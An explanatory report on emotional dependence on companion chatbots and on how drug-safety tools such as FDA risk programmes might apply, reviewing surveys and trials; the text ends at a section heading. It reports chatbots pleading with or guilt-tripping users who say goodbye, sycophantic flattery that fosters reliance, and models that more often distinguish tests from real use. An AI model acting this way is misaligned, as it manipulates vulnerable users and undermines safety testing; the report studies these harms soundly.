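# Managing the risk of emotional dependence on companion chatbots after release

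## What is emotional dependence on a chatbot, and why look for it after release?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that a person has an ongoing personal relationship with, as a friend, partner, confidant or even stand-in parent. The makers of Replika and Character.AI market them for social use. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general assistants designed for tasks, but many people talk to them in much the same way. Most of these relationships look harmless, and some clearly help. In a minority of cases, the user comes to need the chatbot at the expense of sleep, schoolwork or other people. This often becomes apparent only after months of use, when the product is already on the market. Developers and regulators then have to find the harm, measure it and decide what to restrict. Drug regulators have worked on a similar problem for decades, because some medicines also turn out to be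 hard to stop taking.

### What makes a chatbot a companion

The Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science concluded in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that lawmakers gain little by separating companion apps from assistants that people happen to use for company, because the risks come from the underlying language model and from design features that both kinds of product share. Survey data fit this conclusion. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 83% of American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes said they had used ChatGPT in the past six months, more than any other chatbot, and 8% said they had used Character.AI.

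Four features matter most for dependence. A chatbot can have a persona, meaning a stable name, voice and personality. It can store details from earlier conversations and bring them into later ones. It is available at any hour. It also tends towards sycophancy, meaning that it agrees with users and praises them more than they deserve. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) argue in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* that three things matter in combination: a reply fitted to the moment, a shared history and a recognisable character. A character in a novel has a personality but cannot answer a reader's message, and early chatbots could answer but kept no long history. Current companions offer all three, so the exchange can feel mutual even to users who know they are talking to software.

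The flattery is partly a by-product of training procedures that reward answers people perceive as warm and empathic (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026, *Tool or Companion?*). In the Elon University survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much. Other features are more deliberate. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes apps that unlock new abilities for frequent visitors, and bots programmed to seem as if they need a daily visit. Anything like this that a chatbot does to make dependence more likely, such as pleading with a user not to leave, is a reliance-forming behaviour.

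### How many people use them, and for what

About half of American adults use chatbots. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that about a quarter used them daily, including 4% who used them almost constantly. Looking things up was the most common purpose. One in ten had used a chatbot for emotional support, and 4% had used one for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a chart from the same survey. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

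Other polls report far higher numbers. Elon University counted 27% of adult internet users as AI companion users. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, 35% had tried a companion app at least once, though only 8% called themselves frequent users. Most of the gap probably comes from the wording. Elon counted anyone who used AI for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement, which two-thirds of this group selected. Only 20% of the group had used AI for companionship when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%.

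Figures for teenagers vary in the same way. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% said they had discussed feelings or personal problems with it.

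Common Sense Media's much-quoted headline, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, comes from a spring 2025 survey. When Michael Robb presented the survey, he reported that only 33% of teenagers used companions for social interaction and relationships. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that 80% of users spent more time with real friends than with companions, and 67% found talking to AI less satisfying than talking to people.

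### Dependence, as distinct from heavy use and affection

None of those figures measures dependence. A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for emotional needs and find it hard to cut back, and this reliance harms or displaces other parts of their life. Someone who chats for two hours every evening but sleeps well and sees friends at the weekend is a heavy user. They would be dependent if they had tried to stop, kept coming back and dropped those friends, even if they chatted for fewer hours.

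Researchers have not agreed on terms. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found authors using "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably, or defining one in terms of another. Some of the studies were about compulsive use or emotional bonds, but others were about students who let AI do their thinking, which is a different problem with different remedies.

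*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes emotional reliance, overreliance and harm. Emotional reliance means turning to an AI for comfort, which they do not consider a problem in itself. It becomes overreliance when it turns compulsive, crowds out other sources of support or erodes the person's own judgment. They code harm separately. They studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure storytelling. At least one behaviour linked to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and visible harm in 10.5%. A monitoring system that treated every such behaviour as harm would therefore flag about six times as many conversations as showed visible harm. The true ratio could be lower, since a transcript shows only the harm that a user mentions. Emotional dependence, as defined above, requires both the pattern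 of reliance and the harm.

Several things that look like dependence are poor evidence of it:

- **Time spent.** *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can mean casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in managing distress.
- **Intimate disclosure.** The labelling rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, tell the model that does the labelling not to count talk of trauma, grief or money trouble as attachment unless the user also shows emotional dependence on the replies or speaks of a relationship.
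- **Affection.** In the Elon University survey 31% of companion users called their AI a friend, and 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. People miss many things they are not dependent on.
- **Benefit.** Half of the same group (51%) agreed that talking to AI helps when they are stressed or upset. Relief of this kind may be why some people become dependent, but for most it is simply the reason to use the product.

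Questionnaires do not fully solve the problem either. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults whom the researchers classed as dependent disagreed, on average, with the statements on a dependence scale. They scored 2.5 out of 5 on "I always need AI chatbots to be available", compared with 1 for the non-dependent group. The item distinguishes the groups, but a regulator who counted only people who agreed with such statements would miss most dependent users.

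### What it looks like

The fullest collection of concrete signs comes from a 2026 study by Namvarpour and colleagues. They narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities to 3,930, using keywords and a classifier (a model that labels text) that picked out writers who were probably between 13 and 17. On a test set, about 95% of the posts the classifier labelled as a teenager's were labelled correctly, and it missed about a quarter of the posts that teenagers had written.

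One user described talking to the chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another kept choosing it over revising for upcoming exams. A third did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it, because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. One woke to find the site down and had a panic attack. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as though this would hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that it was not real. One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable.

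These are users' own accounts, which the researchers paraphrased to protect the writers, and nobody verified the writers' ages. People post about a habit when it troubles them, so the posts can't show how common such cases are. Some of the posts also describe benefits. One teenager practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the confidence to talk to a crush, and another first tried out pronouns with a chatbot.

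### Which drug terms carry over

Teenagers often call this addiction. Medicine has four related terms, which do not all fit chatbots equally well. *Tolerance* means that a person needs a larger dose for the same effect because the body has adapted. *Withdrawal* is the illness that follows when someone stops or cuts down; with opioids, it brings sweating, cramps, vomiting and sleeplessness. *Physical dependence* is the bodily adaptation that causes withdrawal. It can develop in anyone who takes opioids daily for long enough, including patients who follow their prescription exactly. *Addiction* is compulsive use that a person cannot control and that continues despite harm. A cancer patient on morphine may well be physically dependent without being addicted.

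Addiction is the form of dependence with the closest counterpart in chatbot use. Physical dependence has no plausible counterpart, since no substance enters the body, but psychiatrists already recognise gambling disorder as an addiction that doesn't require a drug. Users also explicitly describe loss of control despite harm. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) sorts 318 posts about Character.AI by self-declared teenagers according to a standard list of the components of behavioural addiction. Sixty posts expressed frustration at being unable to stop, 40 described putting the chatbot ahead of everything else, and 15 told of quitting and going back.

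The evidence that users develop tolerance is weak. Thirteen of the 318 posts described use that began casually and grew, and only five described a need for more time or deeper engagement. The search terms included words such as "addict" and "craving", which should have made signs of tolerance easier to find. Growing use does not itself show tolerance, because the user may just like the chatbot more than before. Showing tolerance would require evidence that the same conversation comforts the user less over time, which forum posts cannot provide.

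Withdrawal is somewhere in between. Users report anxiety and low mood when access ends, and 22 of the posts expressed upset or frustration at changes to the site. But *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* notes that distress after the sudden loss of a digital support may be an expected response, or a form of grief. People are also miserable when a close friend moves away, and we don't usually call that withdrawal. So distress at an outage is worth recording, but it cannot establish dependence without other signs.

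### Why testing before release misses it

Most safety tests of a language model examine single replies. A tester submits a dangerous request, such as one for instructions on self-harm, and checks whether the model refuses. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this suits risks that are fully present in the text being examined. One sympathetic reply to a lonely person is fine on its own, but a few hundred that all favour staying in over seeing people may not be. In the conversations they studied, only 9.8% of users' messages contained any behaviour linked to overreliance, so a grader reading the messages one by one would have found about nine in ten unremarkable.

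A second obstacle is that a trial before release may have too few testers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chatbot makes one user in a thousand dependent within three months. If a developer follows *n* testers for that long, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With 300 testers that is about 26%, so the trial would most likely find nothing. It takes about 3,000 testers to reach 95%, and even then a single case would be easy to attribute to something else. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more a week, and the same rate among them would mean 700,000 dependent people. Experiments are needed to tell whether chatbots cause dependence at all or mainly attract people already prone to it.

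A developer could in principle pay for a trial of that size, but the product would change during the trial, and results from one version may have little bearing on the next. Companies replace their models every few months, and each replacement can change the warmth, wording and memory that a user's bond depends on. In the 2026 Reddit study by Namvarpour and colleagues, one user wanted the old character back with its familiar phrasing, emojis and excited punctuation, and another felt that the character had died with the update.

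Before release, developers can run a model against simulated users and count how often it flatters them or begs them to stay. These tests measure behaviour that encourages reliance, but they can't show harm to real users, such as lost sleep. They have also become less trustworthy because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish a test from real use. JCOTS found a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing and of incident reporting for commercial chatbots, which leaves outsiders with little evidence for assessing them.

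### The vocabulary of drug safety

Medicines pose the same difficulty, since a trial of a few thousand patients will miss a rare or slow harm. Pharmacovigilance is the detection and assessment of a drug's harms after it goes on sale. Suppose doctors send in 40 accounts of liver damage in patients taking a new painkiller. Each is a *spontaneous report*, an account of a suspected harm that was not collected systematically. Together they may form a *signal*, which is information strong enough to justify an investigation but not proof. How worrying the signal is depends on the *denominator*, the number of people who took the drug. Forty cases among 10,000 patients is a rate of 1 in 250, but among ten million it is 1 in 250,000, which may be no higher than the rate in people who never took the drug.

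Opioid painkillers are the medicines most comparable to companion chatbots, because they had real benefits, their makers profited from heavy use, and the harm was dependence. There is also a long record of what warning systems and a formal safety programme did and failed to do about opioids. The programme was a REMS, which the US Food and Drug Administration can require of a drug's maker.

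## Do chatbots cause dependence, and in whom?

Chatbots probably cause dependence in a minority of users, though the direct evidence is thin. Randomised trials show that the way a chatbot behaves can make people more attached to it within a month, but no trial described below has shown a chatbot making someone emotionally dependent in the full sense. The trials are short and mostly recruit ordinary adults, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve an attempt to cause such dependence.

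### What a month of ChatGPT did

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) and a kind of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). A questionnaire scored emotional dependence, including distress at separation and a sense of needing the chatbot, from 1 to 5.

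The differences between the assigned groups were tiny, and dependence was slightly lower with the expressive voice and personal topics, which might be expected to increase it. Compared with participants using text, those with the neutral voice ended 0.07 points less dependent and those with the expressive voice 0.11 points less. People given personal prompts, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, ended 0.06 points less dependent than people who chose their own topics, though slightly lonelier. These comparisons are not purely randomised, because the analysis adjusts for time spent, which the format itself changed (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 4.4 with text). Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can bias the estimate of its effect.

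People usually quote the result about daily usage time, which the researchers did not assign. Participants who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable with real people. The regression coefficient was 0.10 for dependence and 0.03 for loneliness. The extra time may have made them dependent, or they may have talked more because they were already becoming dependent or were having a bad month. The trial can't distinguish these explanations.

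The study by Fang and colleagues also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across all the groups, but they point out that holidays or the season could account for that. There was also little dependence to study, since the average score after the first week was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale.

### Flattery and drawn-out goodbyes

Other researchers have changed one behaviour at a time, most often sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In its most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight turns, people who used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale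 than the other group did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. In a related experiment, changing the tone from warm to machine-like made no difference to people's judgments, so a developer could not fix this by making the same sycophantic replies sound colder.

The "dependence" in the paper's title is mainly a stated wish to return after one conversation. That wish gives companies a commercial reason to keep their chatbots flattering, but it does not by itself show dependence, since people also want to return to a good hairdresser.

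*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people either had no AI or discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging model. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered group moved 0.37 points on a seven-point scale towards asking the AI for advice instead of friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70). Both effects are about 0.2 standard deviations, which means that a random member of the higher-scoring group would score higher than a random member of the other about 56% of the time. The flattered group did not spend less time with other people, so any harm was in how that time felt.

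Some companion apps also use a cruder technique, manipulating users who say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps with 200 short simulated chats each, all ending in a goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer, or described it grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, so the behaviour is avoidable.

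They then tested the same lines on 1,161 adults who had just chatted with a bot for 15 minutes. When the chatbot replied with a polite goodbye, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When it instead said that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained this effect, anger explained some of the extra messages that the pushier lines drew, and enjoyment explained neither. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

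This is good causal evidence, but only about an outcome that lasts 82 seconds. Hearing such lines every night for a year might make a chatbot harder to leave. It might also drive people away, since the same tactics made participants in a further experiment more inclined to quit the app. Heavy users may encounter these lines most, because in real chat logs people were more likely to say goodbye in longer conversations.

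### Does more warmth produce more attachment?

A causal claim is more convincing if a larger dose produces a larger effect. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closest to a dose-finding trial. They trained a "steering vector" *v*, a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. This behaviour includes humour, simulated feelings, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment. They added λ*v* to the model's activity *h*, so λ sets the dose. Positive values make the model warmer and negative values make it colder.

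The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five settings between −1 and +1, and to either personal or political topics. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers were looking for a pattern known from addiction research, in which people come to want something more while liking it less.

On average, warm settings raised sadness at parting by 6 points on a 100-point scale and the intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points, compared with cold settings. Meanwhile, warm models' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session.

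The dose-response relation is therefore curved. Attachment peaked at about λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = +1, where people seem to have found the model overbearing. Kirk and colleagues put the median model released in 2025 at 0.28, on the rising part of the curve. If that still holds for newer models, making them somewhat warmer would increase attachment, and a regulator could not assume that the warmest product is the riskiest.

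Kirk and colleagues also classified how each participant's response to the AI changed over the month. About 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. For every 23 people who got a warm model instead of a cold one, one extra person showed this pattern. When a warm model was combined with personal topics, there was one extra person for every 11.

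These figures are the closest the literature comes to a rate of harm, but they need careful interpretation. The one-in-23 estimate rests on a one-sided test (p = 0.025), and a conventional two-sided test would put it at the border of significance. Participants could fit the pattern without having tried and failed to stop, without damage to anything else, and with sadness at parting that rose only from very slight to slight. The comparison was also with a deliberately cold chatbot, so it cannot show how participants would have fared with no chatbot.

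Giving the model a memory of earlier chats had almost no effect on attachment, although participants clearly noticed it. Personal conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with political ones, whereas personal prompts slightly lowered dependence in the MIT and OpenAI trial. These findings may not conflict, because the comparison group in that trial could talk about anything, including their feelings. Kirk's reliance measure also counts acting on the AI's advice, which is easier to do after discussing a quarrel than after discussing government policy.

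### Loneliness as cause and as effect

Most of the alarming statistics about companions come from surveys, which can link companion use to loneliness even when companions don't cause it, because lonely people may be more likely to use them. Suppose that 200 people in a population of 1,000 are lonely, that 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others use a companion, and that the companion has no effect on anyone. Of the 140 users, 60 (43%) would be lonely, compared with 140 of the 860 non-users (16%). A survey would therefore show users to be about 2.6 times as likely to be lonely as non-users.

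Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. People with smaller social networks were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using it, and people who gave that reason had lower wellbeing. Heavier use overall was associated with higher wellbeing. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) is a news article about this research, and its headline goes further than one survey can support.

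Following the same people over time helps identify causes, because a cause has to come before its effect. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness when loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later disconnection. An interview in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* presents the study as exploratory, and the difference between the two results is a good reason to treat it that way.

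*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 439 of its original 1,182 Character.AI users again after about 12 months. Use at the start had no direct link with later wellbeing. Heavy users at the start tended to remain so, and continued use was associated with lower wellbeing, but this indirect link was only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Less time with other people in person accounted for most of the association between current use and wellbeing. Because the researchers measured in-person time and current chatbot use in the same survey, either could have come first.

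Even with perfect follow-up, an observational study can't fully rule out other causes. Someone whose marriage is ending may turn to a chatbot in March and report severe loneliness in June, which can make the chatbot seem to be the cause. Random assignment avoids this problem because people with failing marriages end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. The trials of flattery and warmth therefore show that particular chatbot behaviours cause particular effects, but they can't show what access to a chatbot does overall, since nearly everyone in them had one.

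One way to test whether a chatbot causes a symptom is to take the chatbot away and see whether the symptom fades. This is called a dechallenge in drug safety. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 ChatGPT users, one group for two weeks and the other for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also met more people face to face. Two weeks after access returned, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

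The result is fragile. Zhao and colleagues had sized the experiment to detect an effect of 0.3, and 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The result is also weak evidence about companionship, because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some replaced it by asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of those who could not bear to stop, the people most important to a study of dependence.

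### The benefits, and how long they last

Talking to a companion chatbot relieves loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that it helped as much as talking to another person and more than the other activities tested. In one experiment, participants talked to a companion every day for a week. According to an earlier version of the paper, a session lowered loneliness by about 7.6 points from an average of 36.6 beforehand, and participants had underestimated how much it would help. The benefit per session shrank over the week. Loneliness also gradually fell in the control group, possibly because a daily check-in felt caring in itself, so the week-long decline is weaker evidence that the chatbot helped than the drop within each session.

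Lasting benefit is harder to find. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models improved people's mood more than cold ones right after a conversation, but this advantage faded over the weeks. At the end of the month, the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This narrow interval means that a month of extra warmth added almost no benefit. The result leaves open whether using a chatbot, warm or cold, is better than using none.

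Companion chatbots are not necessarily more habit-forming than other pastimes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of companion use with three weeks of word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, and four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

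For some users, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no support at all. Over six months, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026, *Engagement-Optimized Care*) studied 18 Americans who used general assistants for emotional support. One had given up therapy because of the cost, and another could not afford even a discounted rate. Participants often described both immediate, non-judgmental help and growing dependency, and many kept using the assistants despite their worries. Eighteen volunteers can't establish how common this is, but their accounts show why the same hours of use could harm someone with attentive friends and help someone facing a two-month wait for a therapist.

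### Who is most at risk

The trials are much better at measuring average effects than at identifying vulnerable people, so nearly all the evidence on who is vulnerable is correlational. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people ended up more dependent if they had used companion apps before, trusted the chatbot more, or thought of it as a friend. People with a strong tendency to become attached to others tended to be lonelier at the end, though not necessarily more dependent. In the first Character.AI survey, the link between companionship use and low wellbeing was stronger among people who used the chatbot intensively and told it more about themselves.

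The user most likely to be at high risk is someone with few close contacts who regularly confides in a chatbot and trusts what it tells them. How long someone has been a user may matter more than how many hours a day they spend on it. In the deactivation experiment, people who had held an account for longer gained more from stopping, but daily use made no difference to how much they gained. Flattery seems to affect a wider range of people, since Cheng and colleagues found that its effects persisted after they controlled for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI.

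The evidence has a serious gap on age. Companionship use was concentrated among younger adults in Kirk's sample, but older participants ended the MIT and OpenAI trial slightly more dependent. The large trials recruited adults, so the evidence on teenagers is still mostly surveys and forum posts like those in the previous section. A 14-year-old may not respond like the average participant in these experiments, who was about 40.

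### Is it an addiction?

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) calls dependence on chatbots a new behavioural addiction. From Reddit accounts, it distinguishes escapist role-play, attachment to a pseudo-social companion, and compulsive pursuit of information ("epistemic rabbit holes"). The case for this view rests on accounts like those of the teenagers in the previous section, with some experimental support from the growing gap between wanting and liking in Kirk's trial. If the three types are real, they may need different treatment, which is a practical reason for having a diagnosis.

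The case for waiting is currently stronger. Kirk and colleagues point to two differences between their findings and established addictions. A stronger dose usually deepens an addiction, but their warmest model put people off. Severe addiction also continues despite harm, whereas their participants on average showed no benefit, but no clear harm either. They think it may be more accurate to say that chatbots displace other activities, taking up time that would otherwise go to sleep, exercise or friends. They acknowledge that vulnerable users may fare much worse.

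Psychiatrists have been cautious in similar cases. Since 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has listed internet gaming disorder only as a condition needing further study. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder, but its definition requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continued use despite harm, normally for at least a year. No chatbot trial described here lasted longer than four weeks, and forum posts cannot establish how a condition progresses. Naming a disorder too early would also label lonely people as disordered when they are getting real comfort from a product. However, regulators don't need a diagnosis before acting on a pattern of harm, just as they don't need one to restrict a misleading subscription.

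### How large an effect monitoring would have to detect

The effects on loneliness and social satisfaction in randomised studies are around 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. A study needs roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold. That is about 390 people per group for an effect of 0.2 and 1,570 for an effect of 0.1, and a large developer has that many users in a few minutes.

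However, the number of users in trouble matters more than the average. Suppose that dependence scores follow a bell curve and that the people in trouble are those more than two standard deviations above the mean, or 2.3% of users. If a new version raises everyone's score by just 0.1 standard deviations, the share rises to 2.9%. That is about six more cases per 1,000 users, a quarter more than before. Detecting the rise would take about 11,000 users in each group if the system recognises every case, and about 22,000 if it misses half of them. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true shape of the curve, but a popular app could easily supply samples of this size, which are far larger than those in any trial described here.

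Even with many users, comparing this month's loneliness scores with last month's could hide a new version's effect or suggest one that doesn't exist. Exam season, a news story or a change in who signs up could move average loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. A developer can avoid this problem by first giving the new version to a random share of users, then following users with and without it for months.

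## How does an FDA risk programme for a drug work?

A risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) is a plan, beyond the warnings on the label, that a drug's maker must carry out to sell the drug. It exists mainly to keep useful but dangerous medicines on the market. Before the law provided for REMS, the makers of a few drugs, including clozapine, were already restricting who could prescribe and receive them. In 2004, Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx, five years after its approval, because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes. After this and several less well-known cases, the U.S. Congress (2007) passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which gave the FDA a general power to require REMS and post-approval safety studies.

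### From decision to review

The current rules are in the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*. The FDA can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) when it decides that the label alone will not keep a drug's benefits above its risks. Officials consider how many people will probably take the drug and for how long, how serious the disease is, how much the drug helps, and how often the same problems as its side effects would occur in these patients without it. The FDA can require a REMS at approval or years later, but after approval it needs new safety information, such as evidence from a trial, reports of suspected harm or published research.

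The law defines harm broadly. An "adverse drug experience" includes abuse, overdose and withdrawal, whether or not anyone thinks the drug was the cause. It counts as serious if it kills someone, puts them in hospital or substantially disrupts their ability to lead a normal life, so dependence on a medicine can qualify as serious.

The FDA then tells the maker what the programme must contain. The maker writes the plan, the FDA reviews and approves it, and the maker runs the programme, as the FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS* explains. If the drug is already on sale, the maker normally has 120 days to submit a plan and the FDA has 180 days to act on it, so ten months can pass before anything changes for patients.

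Once the FDA approves a risk programme, known as a REMS, the drug's maker must assess it at 18 months, at three years and in the seventh year, and often more frequently. Each assessment must cover how far the programme is meeting each of its goals. The FDA can demand changes if the programme controls the risk badly or burdens the health system more than it needs to, and it can also end the programme or remove parts of it. The FDA's *Endothelin Receptor Antagonist REMS Information* describes how the agency dropped the requirements meant to prevent birth defects caused by one class of drugs, while still telling doctors to rule out pregnancy before treatment.

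### What a programme can contain

The only part that every Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) must have is a timetable for assessments. The FDA can add other measures that don't stop anyone from getting the drug. One is a medication guide, a plain-language leaflet that patients receive with the drug. Another is a communication plan, under which the maker sends letters and other information to clinicians. For drugs that carry a risk of overdose or abuse, the FDA can also require special packaging or a safe means of disposal.

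The law lists six "elements to assure safe use", which the FDA may require only for a drug that it would otherwise reject or withdraw. The examples below come from the FDA's guide to participants' roles and from two studies co-written by FDA staff: Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato (2020), in *Adaptation for Regulatory Application*, and Huynh, Toyserkani and Morrato (2021), in *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science*.

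| Element | A drug that has had it |
|---|---|
| Prescribers need training or certification | Alosetron, a bowel drug that can cause dangerous constipation |
| Pharmacies or clinics need certification | Vigabatrin, an epilepsy drug that can damage vision |
| Patients receive the drug only in certain settings | Alemtuzumab, a multiple sclerosis drug given in hospitals and infusion centres |
| Patients need proof of safe conditions, such as a test result | Clozapine, which requires a blood count |
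| Clinicians monitor each patient | Long-acting olanzapine, after which staff watch for sudden delirium or heavy sedation |
| Each patient joins a registry | Tolvaptan, a kidney drug that can injure the liver |

An implementation system can support the elements that concern dispensing. The maker uses it to check whether pharmacies and clinics are following the rules and to try to improve their compliance. The U.S. Code also requires that the elements be in proportion to the risk and not unduly obstruct access, particularly for people who are seriously ill or live far from a clinic.

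When several companies sell versions of the same drug, they may run one shared programme. Separate programmes can overlap. By 2015, clozapine had six registries, and a patient whose pharmacy switched brands could end up in more than one.

In May 2023, 59 of 63 active programmes (94%) had binding elements, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2023). The share has risen from 84% in 2019, partly because the FDA has ended most of the programmes that had only a leaflet or a communication plan. RAPS's *FDA officials discuss REMS transparency efforts* (2024) gives a later total of 67 active programmes, out of 312 since the law took effect.

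### Thalidomide, from prescription to pharmacy

Thalidomide caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies around 1960. Doctors now use it mainly to treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Its programme aims to prevent any pregnancy during treatment, and it can stop a patient at four points:

1. The doctor must have certification. A patient whose doctor lacks it has to find another.
2. The doctor explains the risk and enrols the patient, who signs an agreement. A woman who could become pregnant must use contraception and have negative pregnancy tests before she starts.
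3. For each new prescription, the doctor needs an authorisation from the programme. A woman who could become pregnant needs an up-to-date negative test to get one.
4. A certified pharmacy confirms the authorisation before it hands over the drug. It supplies four weeks' worth at most, with no automatic refills.

The FDA describes the same pattern for drugs that cause birth defects more generally. Patients get a month's supply at a time and need a negative pregnancy test before they can get more. The short supply enforces the testing, because a patient who misses a test runs out of medicine within weeks.

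The programme's results look good, but the evidence is limited. *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by the maker of thalidomide and its relative lenalidomide, in which 96% of patients said they followed the birth control rules and 98% understood the risk to a fetus. The company controlled these patients' supply of the drug, so some may have given the answers they thought it wanted. The figures also don't show how many pregnancies the programme prevented.

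This weakness is common. Process measures count what a programme did, such as how many doctors it trained, and outcome measures count the harm it was meant to reduce. Toyserkani and colleagues examined the assessment plans of 18 programmes with binding elements. The plans had a median of 31 measures, with a median of 18 on implementation and 2.5 on effectiveness, even though the researchers counted patients' knowledge and behaviour as effectiveness along with their health. A maker can report that every pharmacist completed the training without knowing whether fewer patients came to harm.

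### What patients and doctors report

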